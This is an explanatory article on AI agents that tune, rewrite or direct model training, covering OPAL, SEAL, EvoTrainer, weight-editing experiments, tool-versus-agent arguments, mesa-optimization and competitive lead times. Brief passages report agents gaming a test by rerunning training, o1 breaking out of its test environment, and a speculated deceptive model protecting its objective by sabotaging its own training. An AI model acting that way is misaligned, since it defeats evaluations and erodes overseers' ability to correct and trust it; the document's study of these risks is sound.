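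Karpathy has already run into this problem in his nanochat project, with a setting that people had tuned. Batches of half a million tokens suited a model with 12 layers, but when he trained a model with 26 layers, doubling the batch size cut the training time by 5%. The project's leaderboard therefore accepts a faster recipe only if it is likely to work for networks of different depths.

Karpathy expects the large laboratories to have agents tune small models and move the best ideas to larger and larger ones, with people contributing "on the edges". People already develop recipes by scaling up from small models, but the decisions get harder as the models grow. His training script had 630 lines, while a large developer's code is far longer and runs across thousands of GPUs. Each trial also takes more compute, so an agent can no longer learn from hundreds of failures.

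A planned test from the research community OpenRSI would measure this directly. An agent would have to design an update rule that works on six model sizes, from 550 million to 2.5 billion weights. A run takes 18 GPU-hours at the smallest size and 2,932 at the largest, and testing one idea at all six sizes takes about 3,600. With a budget of 18,432 GPU-hours, the agent could test only five ideas this way. It would have to rule out most of the others on small models without discarding those that help only on large ones.

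## Letting an agent change a training run in progress

The agents in the speedrun and in Athanor learned from finished trials. When a run lasts months, engineers can't wait for it to finish, so they change the recipe while the model trains. Language models can now do some of this work. The measured gains are largest where nobody had tuned the recipe, and much of the benefit comes from the agent's first change.

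### What engineers do during a run

In 2022 Susan Zhang and colleagues at Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, along with the engineers' training logbook. The run took about two months on 992 GPUs, and hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. The loss also diverged several times, and the engineers usually responded by returning to an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the run), lowering the learning rate and continuing.

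The engineers had to choose a checkpoint from before the trouble began. The run used 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds very small gradients to zero, so the program multiplied the loss by a large factor and cut that factor whenever numbers overflowed. The engineers noticed that the factor collapsed when the loss diverged, so they restarted from checkpoints saved before it collapsed. They also lowered the limit on gradient size early in the run. At one point they replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent, but progress stalled and they switched back.

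Google's engineers skipped data instead when they trained PaLM, also in 2022. After a loss spike, they went back about 100 steps and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches. Training on the same batches from a different checkpoint caused no spike, so the data alone was not the cause. DeepSeek's automatic rewind handles spikes with a rule that people wrote in advance, whereas a language model could also respond to problems that no existing rule covers.

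### OPAL, an agent that rewrites the update rule

*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called OPAL. While a network trains, Claude Opus 5.5 can rewrite both the program that measures the state of the run and the program that serves as the update rule. At set intervals, the agent reads the latest measurements and either edits the programs or leaves them alone.

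In one image-generation run, the agent measured the cosine between consecutive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine was about −0.22 in one small part of the network, a sign that the steps were overshooting, as they did in the one-weight example with a learning rate of 0.3. The agent cut that part's learning rate first to 0.3 and later to 0.15 times the official value. It raised the learning rate where the cosine was slightly positive.

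The most informative test used a small language model with 125 million weights, trained on a gigabyte of Amharic text. The score is the number of bits the model uses to encode an unseen sentence, so lower is better.

| Recipe | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Official recipe, fixed | 83.48 |
| Agent, starting from the official recipe | 81.11 |
| Best recipe from a learning-rate sweep, fixed | 80.89 |
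| Agent, starting from the swept recipe | 80.73 |

The official recipe was a weak baseline. It used one learning rate, 0.0001, for 350 languages, and the sweep found that 0.002 with stronger weight decay worked much better for Amharic. This tuning gained 2.59 bits. From the same starting point, the agent gained 2.37 bits, or 92% as much, in one run instead of the sweep's four, which is useful for someone who can do only one run.

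It is much weaker evidence that reacting during the run helps. Once the recipe was well tuned, the agent improved on it by only 0.16 bits, or 0.2%. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so the 0.2% improvement could be due to chance.

The agent could also change more of the training setup than the sweep did. In the run that started from the swept recipe, the agent first switched the 48 main weight matrices from AdamW to Muon. Bai and colleagues had tried Muon in only two of their fixed recipes, so a better-tuned Muon recipe might have done as well without an agent.

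According to the log of that run, the agent had 200 chances to intervene but changed the update rule only seven times, all in the first 18% of training. One of those changes, raising Muon's momentum from 0.95 to 0.975, increased the loss and made the weights grow, and the agent reversed it at its next decision.

### Images, bad data and the cost of waiting

For image generation, Bai and colleagues measured FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. OPAL improved the FID of the image generator LightningDiT-XL/1 by about 16%, both without guidance (from 5.15 to 4.33) and with it (from 2.18 to 1.83). Guidance steers the generated images towards the requested category. The official recipe used AdamW, and the agent's first edit moved most of the network to Muon. A second generator, RAEv2-B, was already trained with a version of Muon, and its FID improved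 by only 6%, from 3.39 to 3.19.

A test with corrupted data gives better evidence that an agent can learn within a run. The researchers trained an image classifier and, without telling the agent, replaced the data with random images and labels during four stretches. The first two stretches lowered OPAL's test accuracy by 50 and 66 points, about as much as they lowered the accuracy of fixed optimizers. The agent then wrote a filter that held back any batch with a loss far above that of recent clean batches. The third stretch lowered OPAL's accuracy by 12 points and the fourth didn't lower it, while the comparison optimizers with built-in protection against spikes lost 28 to 76 points each time. An engineer who expected corrupted batches could have written the same filter beforehand. The agent's advantage was that it needed no warning, but it wrote the filter only after two large drops in accuracy.

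If training stops while the agent thinks, a run takes 1.3 to 4.4 times as long. OPAL can instead keep training and apply each edit when it arrives, which adds 1% to 14% to the running time. On the Amharic model, the typical edit took effect 65 updates late. That is soon enough to adjust a schedule but may be too late to stop a sudden divergence. In the LightningDiT run, two versions of a new measuring program arrived too late to run, and the agent had to write it a third time.

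The agent's roughly 100 decisions in that run cost $6.42, compared with about $510 for the GPUs. But the current code can't yet handle models split across many GPUs. Bai and colleagues ran most experiments once and a few three times. Gains were smaller on the nanoGPT speedrun, whose recipe many people had already tuned.

### How much comes from the first change

In *RSI-Opt*, Lu, Sun and Lin (2026) ran the control that the Amharic test lacks. They let an agent like OPAL make its first change to the update rule, then replayed that change in a new run with no further decisions. They compared this replay with an agent that decided only once and one that could decide 20 times.

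The scores below are averages over two groups of three small tasks. They give the improvement over the original recipe, in standard deviations of that recipe's results across random seeds.

| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe with the best of five learning rates | 3.46 | 0.49 |
| Agent's first change, then frozen | 10.72 | 6.35 |
| Agent with one decision | 9.43 | 6.12 |
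| Agent with 20 decisions | 10.48 | 8.71 |

The later decisions added nothing on the first group. On the second, the first change alone gave 73% of the full agent's gain. So reacting during a run can help, but choosing a better recipe near the start matters more. The scores are large partly because results vary little between runs of the original recipe. On a language model with 34 million weights, for example, the agent lowered the loss from 4.480 to 4.332. That is an improvement of 18.5 standard deviations, because the standard deviation across the original recipe's runs was only about 0.008.

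All these results used Claude Opus 5.5. When GPT-5.5 did the same job, some models turned out worse than they did with the original recipe. For a network that solves Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the average error rose from 0.041 to 0.141.

Agents can also make results less predictable. On an image task where Bai and colleagues had introduced some wrong labels, accuracy varied between seeds by 1.7 points with the original recipe, 3.5 with Opus 5.5 and 7.1 with GPT-5.5. Average accuracy was still higher with Opus (78.7%) than with the original recipe (73.8%), while GPT-5.5 averaged 72.5%.

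Lu and colleagues also had another agent write a playbook of advice and tested code from earlier runs. On six tasks that had not informed the playbook, it raised GPT-5.5's average score from −0.36 to 3.11 but lowered Opus 5.5's from 5.22 to 4.87. The playbook seems to help an agent that would otherwise choose badly. Running its code without an agent to adapt it gave a score of −21.8 on the three machine-learning tasks among the six, so the code still had to be checked to make sure it suited the network.

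A team that tries an in-run agent can repeat this control with one more run. It should save the first edited update rule and train with it from the start. If the result is as good, the team can use that rule as a fixed recipe and avoid the extra uncertainty.

### doubleAI's code layers

OPAL does not change the network's structure. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that can, as well as changing the data, the loss and the update rule. During training, the agent looks inside the network for things the network fails to learn, writes a small program that supplies them, and inserts the program as a new "code layer". Gradient descent continues to train the rest of the network, including how much it relies on the new layer.

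The argument for code layers is that a program can apply the same rule to every input. A sorting procedure works on 13 items as well as on 12 or 16, but a network trained on lists of 12 and 16 may learn patterns that hold only at those lengths. doubleAI tested this on CLRS-Text, a set of classical algorithms written as text. A Transformer trained in the usual way handled the sizes it had seen but was right only 33% of the time on sizes in between, and doubling the training did not fix this. Adding code layers during training raised accuracy on the in-between sizes to 79%.

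CLRS-Text is a favourable test for code layers, because short programs can solve its problems exactly. doubleAI acknowledges that code can't capture the countless statistical patterns in a large body of text. The result suggests code layers could help where a network has to follow a precise rule, but it doesn't show that they would improve general language training.

In another experiment, doubleAI compared layers added during training with the same layers present from the start, and found that timing matters. This is the right control for an agent that changes a run in progress, because if a layer helps only when it is added midway, copying the finished architecture into a new run won't reproduce the gain.

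The company's most striking result used a finished model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, as both the agent and the model it worked on. The agent used a code layer that reads the model's hidden states (the numbers that pass between layers). The model's accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%.

The two contests have about 60 questions between them, so seven points is roughly four questions. With one attempt at each, chance could easily produce a difference that large. Repeated attempts would reduce this uncertainty, but the model might still have chosen the layer because it suited these particular questions. A convincing test would use questions not used in the design, give the original model the same amount of computation per answer, and compare the layer with a dummy one. Without those controls, 71% is weak evidence that a model can redesign itself in a generally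 useful way.

### SEAL, a model that writes its own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let a model prepare its own fine-tuning. In their method, SEAL, the model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", which contains training examples and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. An ordinary fine-tuning program then carries it out. To teach a model facts from a passage, SEAL repeats four steps:

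1. The model writes several sets of notes that draw out what the passage implies.
2. A separate copy of the model trains on each set, using LoRA.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the notes that led to the best answers, so that it writes more notes like them.

Zweiger and colleagues first tried GRPO and PPO for the last step, the outer loop, but training was unstable, so they used the simpler method of imitating the successes.

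After fine-tuning on the passage itself, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly. Fine-tuning on notes it wrote before the outer loop raised this to 39.7%, and notes it wrote after the outer loop raised it to 47.0%. So nearly half the gain came from turning the passage into notes, and the rest from learning to write better ones. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%.

In a second test, a billion-weight model chose training settings and ways of varying the examples for a set of visual puzzles. After the outer loop, 29 of its 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before. The test set had only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each. The researchers had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best human-designed settings, and SEAL still did worse than those settings.

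SEAL's main weakness is forgetting. As a model learned a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones fell. The reward depends only on the current passage, so it doesn't penalize notes that damage older knowledge. Testing each copy on earlier material too would address this directly, but it would add to the compute already needed to fine-tune on every self-edit.

The model also has less control than the name "self-adapting" suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. In SEAL, a self-edit specifies only data and settings, and people choose the method that uses them to update the weights.

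### EvoTrainer, changes between reinforcement learning runs

Reinforcement learning is harder to supervise, because the score can rise even when the reward is faulty. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 studies each completed run, proposes changes to the recipe and writes new tools for diagnosing problems. The system works between runs, so a failed change doesn't damage a model that is still training. People approve each launch and confirm which version to keep.

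One such diagnosis came from its work on software repair, where the main reward was 1 for a repair that passed hidden tests. The recipe also gave 0.1 for searching the code before editing it and 0.1 for testing after an edit. If one failed attempt searched first and another tested afterwards, both earned 0.1, so GRPO reinforced neither over the other. The agent raised the reward for testing to 0.15, which broke the ties.

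A model with 9 billion weights solved 30.2% of the held-out software tasks before reinforcement learning, 33.8% after training with the researchers' own best recipe and 38.2% after training with EvoTrainer's. EvoTrainer's lead over the researchers' recipe equals between three and four of the 77 tasks. The researchers gave the model eight attempts at each task but used only one random seed, and they designed both EvoTrainer and the recipe it beat. The result is promising, but the comparison needs more seeds before a team can rely on the difference.

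### Who acts on whom

In most of these systems, one model makes decisions about another model's training. In two further experiments in the table, a language model directly edits the weights of a network that has already been trained.

| System | Decision-maker | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| OPAL | Claude Opus 5.5 | The update rule of another network, during its run |
| EvoTrainer | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human approval | The recipe for another model, between runs |
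| Weight-space programming | GPT-6 Astra | The weights of a small Qwen model |
| Self-rewriting | A Qwen model with 27 billion weights | The weights of a copy of itself |
| doubleAI's last test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | A layer added to the same model |
| SEAL | The model in training | Its own fine-tuning data and settings |

A separate agent has a practical advantage, because a bad edit can ruin the run without harming the agent. The engineers can then return to a checkpoint. The agent can also be far more capable than the network it edits. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve a model with 0.8 billion weights. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on a set of mathematics questions rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

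The edit mostly corrected a tendency to repeat the same reasoning, which the prompt had mentioned as a possible problem. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit amounts to activation steering, a known technique that pushes a network's internal activity in a fixed direction.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model the same kind of access to a copy of itself. The 27-billion-weight model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. The best of the other three edits raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, partly because fewer answers ran out of space. A 9-billion-weight model from the same family submitted an edit that reduced its copy's accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The damage was limited to the copy because the model doing the editing never changed.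 Every session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not build on one another.

SEAL comes closest to a model acting on itself, because the model that learns from the best notes then writes the next ones. Improvements can therefore build up, but so can damage over a long series of updates. Zweiger and colleagues note that a separate teacher could write the self-edits instead. That might change little, since SEAL's notes beat GPT-4.1's by only 0.7 points in their tests.

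## Judging whether a system directs its own training

SEAL's model writes its own lessons, while Athanor's agents run a long project to train a different model. Both could pass for "AI that trains AI", but they differ in how much they act as agents and in whether they work on themselves. Five questions help to tell such systems apart:

1. Do the system's choices depend on feedback from training?
2. Does it plan over several steps, accepting a worse result now for a better one later?
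3. Does it set the objective, or only serve one that people chose?
4. Is it the model being trained, or that model's direct predecessor?
5. Does the arrangement persist, so that the improved model makes the next round of decisions?

Feedback and planning are signs of agency, while identity and persistence make training self-directed. The objective matters because it determines what counts as an improvement.

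Using feedback isn't enough to show that a system directs its own training. Adam uses past gradients to scale each step, and it isn't generally considered an agent. Planning is harder to recognise. Meta-training gave VeLO a pattern of changing step sizes that can look like foresight, but VeLO has no explicit procedure for comparing possible futures. CompoundingKernel's controller came closer to planning when it ordered a rewrite that made a kernel much slower at first.

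| Question | Learned optimizer (VeLO) | Architecture search (Zoph and Le) | Research agents (Athanor) | Self-editing model (SEAL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses feedback? | Yes: gradients and loss | Yes: accuracy of each network | Yes: test scores | Yes: answers after fine-tuning |
| Plans several steps? | No | No | Yes: orders the training stages | Barely: writes one set of notes at a time |
| Sets the objective? | No | No | No | No |
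| Is the model in training? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Persists into the next model? | No | No | No | Yes, from round to round |

Athanor's agents show the most agency but no self-direction, while SEAL shows a lot of self-direction but little agency. GPT-5.6 Sol's work on Luna resembles Athanor because Luna is Sol's smaller sibling, not its successor. A system with high agency and high self-direction would plan the training of its own successor, which would then plan the training of the next one.

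None of the four sets its own objective. Even doubleAI's agent, which can change the loss during training, has to raise an accuracy score that people chose. The agents in InnovationEval that reran training in the hope of getting better checkpoints defeated the purpose of the test, but they were still trying to raise its score.

### The proof that agents include tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* has a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can give any answer that a tool can, and it can also act. If *T* is the set of behaviours open to the tool and *A* the set open to the agent, then *A* contains everything in *T*, so

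$$\max_{a \in A} V(a) \;\ge\; \max_{t \in T} V(t)$$

where *V* measures performance. When acting doesn't help, the agent can decline to act and tie with the tool. When acting helps, it can win.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best behaviour available to each system, which may not be the behaviour each one learns. Branwen attaches the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon for its exploration to be worthwhile. The inequality also omits the cost of control, unless *V* already includes it.

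The slot-machine experiments show how the condition about data can fail. Duan and colleagues' network could represent the Gittins strategy, but reinforcement learning didn't find it. Agents that change a run in progress can do more harm. GPT-5.5 could have tied with the recipe for Burgers' equation by leaving it alone, but its changes more than tripled the average error.

Exploration is worthwhile only if enough later runs benefit from it. Claude Fable 5's search on the speedrun would need thousands of further runs to save as much compute as it used, but a developer trains its largest model only once. Controlling a run with OPAL slows it considerably if training has to wait for the agent's decisions. A team comparing an agent with a fixed recipe should subtract the search compute and the delay from the agent's gains before applying the inequality.

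Branwen's essay has two replies to such doubts besides the claim that agents win in the limit. One is that tools are brittle outside routine use. A Go program trained only on human games can respond badly to a hopeless line of play, because good players avoid such lines and the data contains few examples of them. An agent that explores will have reached those positions by mistake and learned from them. The nearest equivalent in training is OPAL's filter for corrupted batches.

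The other reply is that a tool can become an agent through the way people use it. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, but Branwen calls it a "secret agent". Drivers follow its directions and change the traffic, Google Maps receives data about the new traffic, and Google presumably tests variations of the product to increase its use. Something similar could happen to a program that recommends training settings if its developers kept whichever version's recommendations engineers followed most often.

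A participant in the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* proposes that a tool works out its answer separately from how it presents it, so it doesn't pick a presentation for its effect on the reader. By that standard, the program stays a tool if its developers score it on how well its settings work when used, but moves towards agency if they score it on how often engineers approve them.

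### The frozen-recipe objection

Even if an agent is the best way to find a training method, it may not be needed once the method is found. The search that produced Lion is over, and any training program can now run the resulting short formula. Disco57 stayed frozen while it trained agents in new games. The Step Law summarizes 3,700 runs in two equations. Feedback was essential to finding all three, but users don't have to repeat the search.

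This objection limits Branwen's claim without refuting it, because an agent might still have to do the original search. It moves the argument to how often conditions change enough to require a new one. If a frozen recipe captures most of the gain, an agent that stays on during the run has to justify itself with the remainder:

$$\text{gain from later decisions} > \text{cost of making them}$$

In OPAL's run on Amharic text, the agent started from the well-tuned recipe and improved the score by 0.2%, which is equivalent to roughly 4% in compute by Qiu and colleagues' conversion. Running the agent alongside training adds 1% to 14% to the running time, which could cancel out the gain. Lu and colleagues' replays also suggest that keeping an agent running may add little, since freezing its first change kept most or all of the gain.

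Some choice can help a lot even when more elaborate choice adds little, as an example from queueing theory in Branwen's essay shows. People who join the shorter of two randomly chosen queues face a much shorter worst-case delay than people who join one at random. Adding a third or fourth queue to choose from helps far less.

Freezing works badly when the right choice depends on something nobody knows before the run. SEAL's notes depend on the passage, and doubleAI reports that the timing of a code layer matters. But a frozen rule can still react during the run, as DeepSeek's spike detector does. A live agent is therefore most useful for problems that are both unexpected and too varied for a short rule.

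### Drexler's separate services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) builds a broader theory on the same separation between finding a method and using it, distinguishing learning from competence. People combine the two in one brain, but a released AI system can be fixed software that performs well and learns nothing. A separate development process can collect data from many copies, train an improved version, test it and release it, without any part of the process having to modify itself.

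Drexler applies this to AI research, which he divides into loosely connected tasks such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. None requires competence at everything, so a separate bounded service could automate each. As the services improve, they speed up the development of better services, so progress could compound without any single system improving itself. Drexler says this process could produce self-transforming agents but would not require them.

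He also argues that this arrangement would be easier to control. Engineers can test components separately, use one service to critique another's output, and limit the information each one receives and retains. Stronger optimization for a bounded task should narrow a system's behaviour, because effort spent on anything else is wasted. Drexler acknowledges that combinations of services might behave in unexpected ways, and that good services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

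Much of the evidence fits Drexler's view. AlphaEvolve improves kernels, Puzzle reshapes trained models and DataRater filters text, but none of them trains itself. The main surprise is that one general model has filled roles he expected specialised systems to fill. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote kernels in CompoundingKernel, changed update rules in OPAL and ran post-training in Athanor, though the tasks were bounded and its weights stayed fixed. Four years after his report, Drexler accepted that language models had made general agents more accessible than he had thought.

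Giving a system a limited task also may not limit its behaviour. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Drexler's argument about efficiency can still hold despite such incidents, but his argument about control then depends on the limits that engineers enforce from outside the system.

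### Barak's intelligence forklift

In the post *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak questions whether intelligence needs agency. He compares intelligence with strength. Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram load 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker than she is, but with a forklift he is stronger. In the same way, a person or a simple program can supply the goals while a language model supplies the intelligence.

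In a later reply to Branwen's essay, Barak accepted that people will build useful agents but argued about where their intelligence comes from. Barak estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind a chatbot like GPT-3.5 went into predicting a fixed collection of text. This training is hard to beat because its feedback is plentiful and immediate. A 1,000-token passage gives the model about 1,000 prediction errors to learn from, while a 1,000-token answer under GRPO gets a single reward, after the model has finished writing it.

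That explains why developers start with prediction, but the percentage measures computation, not intelligence. It would also be lower for a model with a long stage of reinforcement learning. A larger gap in the argument is that someone still has to choose the fixed dataset and the training recipe. An agent could make those choices for a model that never acts. Barak and Branwen can therefore both be right if an agent designs the training and the model learns mostly through plain prediction.

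A model trained to predict may still have agency. Branwen points out that GPT-3 learned to imitate agents purely by predicting text. Barak agrees that a model that isn't an agent can play the part of one with suitable fine-tuning or a prompt. *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* concludes that many agents with competing goals could share the same underlying model, which makes a world of many agents more likely than one dominated by a single agent.

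### Byrnes on who writes the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects people to write the learning algorithm behind human-level AI. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he accepts that an outer loop may tune learning rates or numbers of layers, but doubts that it will be the "lead designer", producing a learning procedure whose principles nobody understands.

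The argument depends on which programs suit automated design. An image classifier is ideal because it runs in a fraction of a second and needs far more detail about shapes and colours than anyone could write by hand. Learning algorithms are poorly suited because they can take weeks to run, which limits a search to few trials, and because they rest on fairly simple principles that people can work out. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments. If each experiment had shown only whether to keep or drop a change, together they would have supplied at most 700 bits, about as much as 88 characters of plain text. The rest of the design had to come from the starting script and from what the language model had already learned.

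Byrnes adds that an algorithm hidden in a network's weights would run slowly. A network might learn to imitate a sorting procedure through matrix multiplications, while ordinary code can use the chip's memory and comparison instructions directly.

Branwen objected in the comments that Byrnes had ignored the research on this subject, including learned optimizers, evolving populations of game-playing agents and a 2021 search by John Co-Reyes and colleagues. That search had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the idea behind DQN's targets. Byrnes replied that the search had filled in one missing formula in a large human-written program, and that its designers had deliberately made the search space broad enough to include existing methods.

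Results since then mostly favour Byrnes. When Moudgil and colleagues isolated the learned part of Celo2, they found that it added almost nothing to Muon's hand-designed step. DiscoRL's learned rule is the best counterexample, though people designed the framework in which it operates.

Research agents weaken the argument in a different way. A language model starts with what it has learned from published research, so it doesn't have to discover an algorithm from a few hundred scores. It can also write ordinary, readable code, which avoids the loss of speed. Byrnes's reasons for preferring engineers to blind search therefore apply equally to research agents. Whether agents can replace the engineers depends on whether they can invent methods, and so far they have mainly recombined known ones.

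### Mesa-optimization

A model can also become an optimizer without anyone designing it to be one. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this mesa-optimization. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A system can produce useful results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so.

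Gradient descent, the usual base optimizer, searches for weights that do well on the base objective, such as minimizing a loss. If the resulting network itself performs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the goal of its search is the mesa-objective. Training determines the mesa-objective, which may differ from the base objective that programmers chose.

Suppose an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, it would earn the same reward whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second goal would navigate skilfully to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" for the task of making an agent's learned goal match the objective it was trained on.

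A learned optimizer such as VeLO updates the model being trained, whereas a mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself optimizes. Researchers build a learned optimizer to optimize and judge it by how well it does so. Hubinger and colleagues call the process that produces it meta-optimization, from the Greek for "above", and chose "mesa" to suggest "below". A bad learned optimizer usually results in a high loss, but a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective can have a very low loss until conditions change.

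The networks that learned to play slot machines while their weights were frozen come closest to crossing this line. Hubinger and colleagues say this research seems closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other work of the time, because its designers wanted a learning procedure to form inside the network. Language models that learn in context may also be mesa-optimizers, but learning from a prompt doesn't by itself show that a model searches for ways to reach a goal.

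Hubinger and colleagues point out that one of Drexler's services, in the middle of a chain, could be both a meta-optimizer for the service it builds and a mesa-optimizer relative to the service that built it. The middle service's objective could then shape the next system, even though no system edits itself.

Hubinger and colleagues speculate that a deceptive model might protect its mesa-objective by making its performance collapse whenever gradient descent began to change that objective. A model that writes its own training data, as SEAL does, could protect its objective more directly by favouring examples that preserve it. Experiments with self-editing models have not shown this. The scores in those experiments might not reveal it, because they measure whether a model answers correctly, which a model with the wrong objective can also do.

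## Estimating the competitive pressure

A developer may adopt a system that directs its own training, despite distrusting it, for fear that a rival will adopt one first. This fear is more reasonable if the rival would gain a large lead. A better training recipe usually gives a lead of days or weeks, but faster research can give a lead of months, which makes the argument for keeping an agent running much stronger.

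### Converting a gain into lead time

Suppose two developers have equal compute, and the amount each uses for its largest run grows by a factor of *g* every year. One of them finds a recipe that is *k* times as efficient. The other can match the result by using *k* times as much compute, so it falls behind by the time its compute takes to grow that much:

$$\text{lead in years}=\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

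If compute grows fourfold a year, a 1.1-fold gain is worth ln 1.1 / ln 4 ≈ 0.069 years, or about 25 days. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts actual growth since 2020 at about fivefold a year, with a 90% range of four to six. Over that range, the same gain is worth 19 to 25 days.

| Gain | Example | Lead if compute grows 5× a year | Lead if it grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | AlphaEvolve's kernel in Gemini's training | 2 days | 4 days |
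| 1.1 | Muon on the largest model Wen and colleagues tested | 22 days | 38 days |
| 1.4 | Muon with well-scaled settings | 76 days | 134 days |
| 1.87 | DataRater on a messy dataset | 142 days | 249 days |

The last column matters because compute growth may slow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, and the leading developers have outpaced that by taking a larger share. Epoch AI expects their growth could depend much more on total chip production within a few years. Longer training runs have also contributed about 1.4-fold a year to developers' compute growth, and Epoch AI estimates they will reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If compute grows more slowly, it takes more days of that growth to match the gain from a better training recipe, so the pressure to find better recipes could rise as adding chips gets harder.

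The formula assumes the rival has to wait for its compute to grow. A rival with money and spare chips can close a 1.1-fold gap at once by using 10% more chips. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. The product of these two rates, 5.2, is close to the measured growth in compute, so most of that growth comes from spending more.

Rivals also improve their own training methods. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. With compute also growing fivefold a year, total progress is 14-fold a year, and the lead from a 1.1-fold gain shrinks to 13 days. A developer would need about eleven such gains every year to match the 2.8-fold trend. It could therefore miss one discovery without falling far behind,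 but would soon do so if it stopped finding improvements.

### When gains add up

Efficiency gains multiply, so the lead times they provide add up. Ten gains of 10% each make a training recipe 2.6 times as efficient, which is a 216-day lead if compute grows fivefold a year. But if each gain is half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total levels off at about 21%, or a 44-day lead, however long the search continues.

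Results from a single component tend to follow the second pattern. CompoundingKernel's search, for example, made most of its gains early. Gains can also overlap, since a team that replaces the Muon rule with a learned optimizer doesn't get the full benefit of both. A developer can keep making gains by moving to new components and ideas, but this depends on how fast it can do research.

### What rivals can copy

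A developer can keep getting *cheaper runs* without the agent by reusing the recipe it found, and rivals can do the same once they learn the recipe. Muon, for example, spread to several large developers within two years of its publication. Keeping a recipe secret prolongs the advantage, though not indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities. That gap also reflects differences in compute, data and other factors, so copying one known technique should take less time.

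*Faster research* does need a continuing agent, because each experiment raises new questions that can't be answered with a fixed recipe. Rivals can rent the models a developer has released, so the developer's advantage depends on how much better its internal model is than those and how long it stays private.

*Savings in researchers' time* come from handing coding, debugging and monitoring to a model. Researchers must keep using the model to keep saving time, but they can direct every task themselves, so the model doesn't need to direct its own training. Any rival can buy most of this help at the published price, so it gives a lasting lead only to a developer whose own model is better than those on sale.

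### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) mainly measures how much the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year. Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human work. Before June, total agent time had been below total human time.

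OpenAI also counted more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since it began tracking them in January 2025. Its available compute had grown as well, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. Requests for human technical help fell, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. Agents still did very little of the high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These figures show that researchers find agents useful, but hours of agent work are an input to research, and OpenAI did not estimate how much faster its models improve because of that work.

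Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude models were writing over 80% of the code the company merged. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output.

Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small network and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code is and do not represent speed-ups of real training. They are better evidence that the models improved than that Anthropic's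 own training runs became cheaper.

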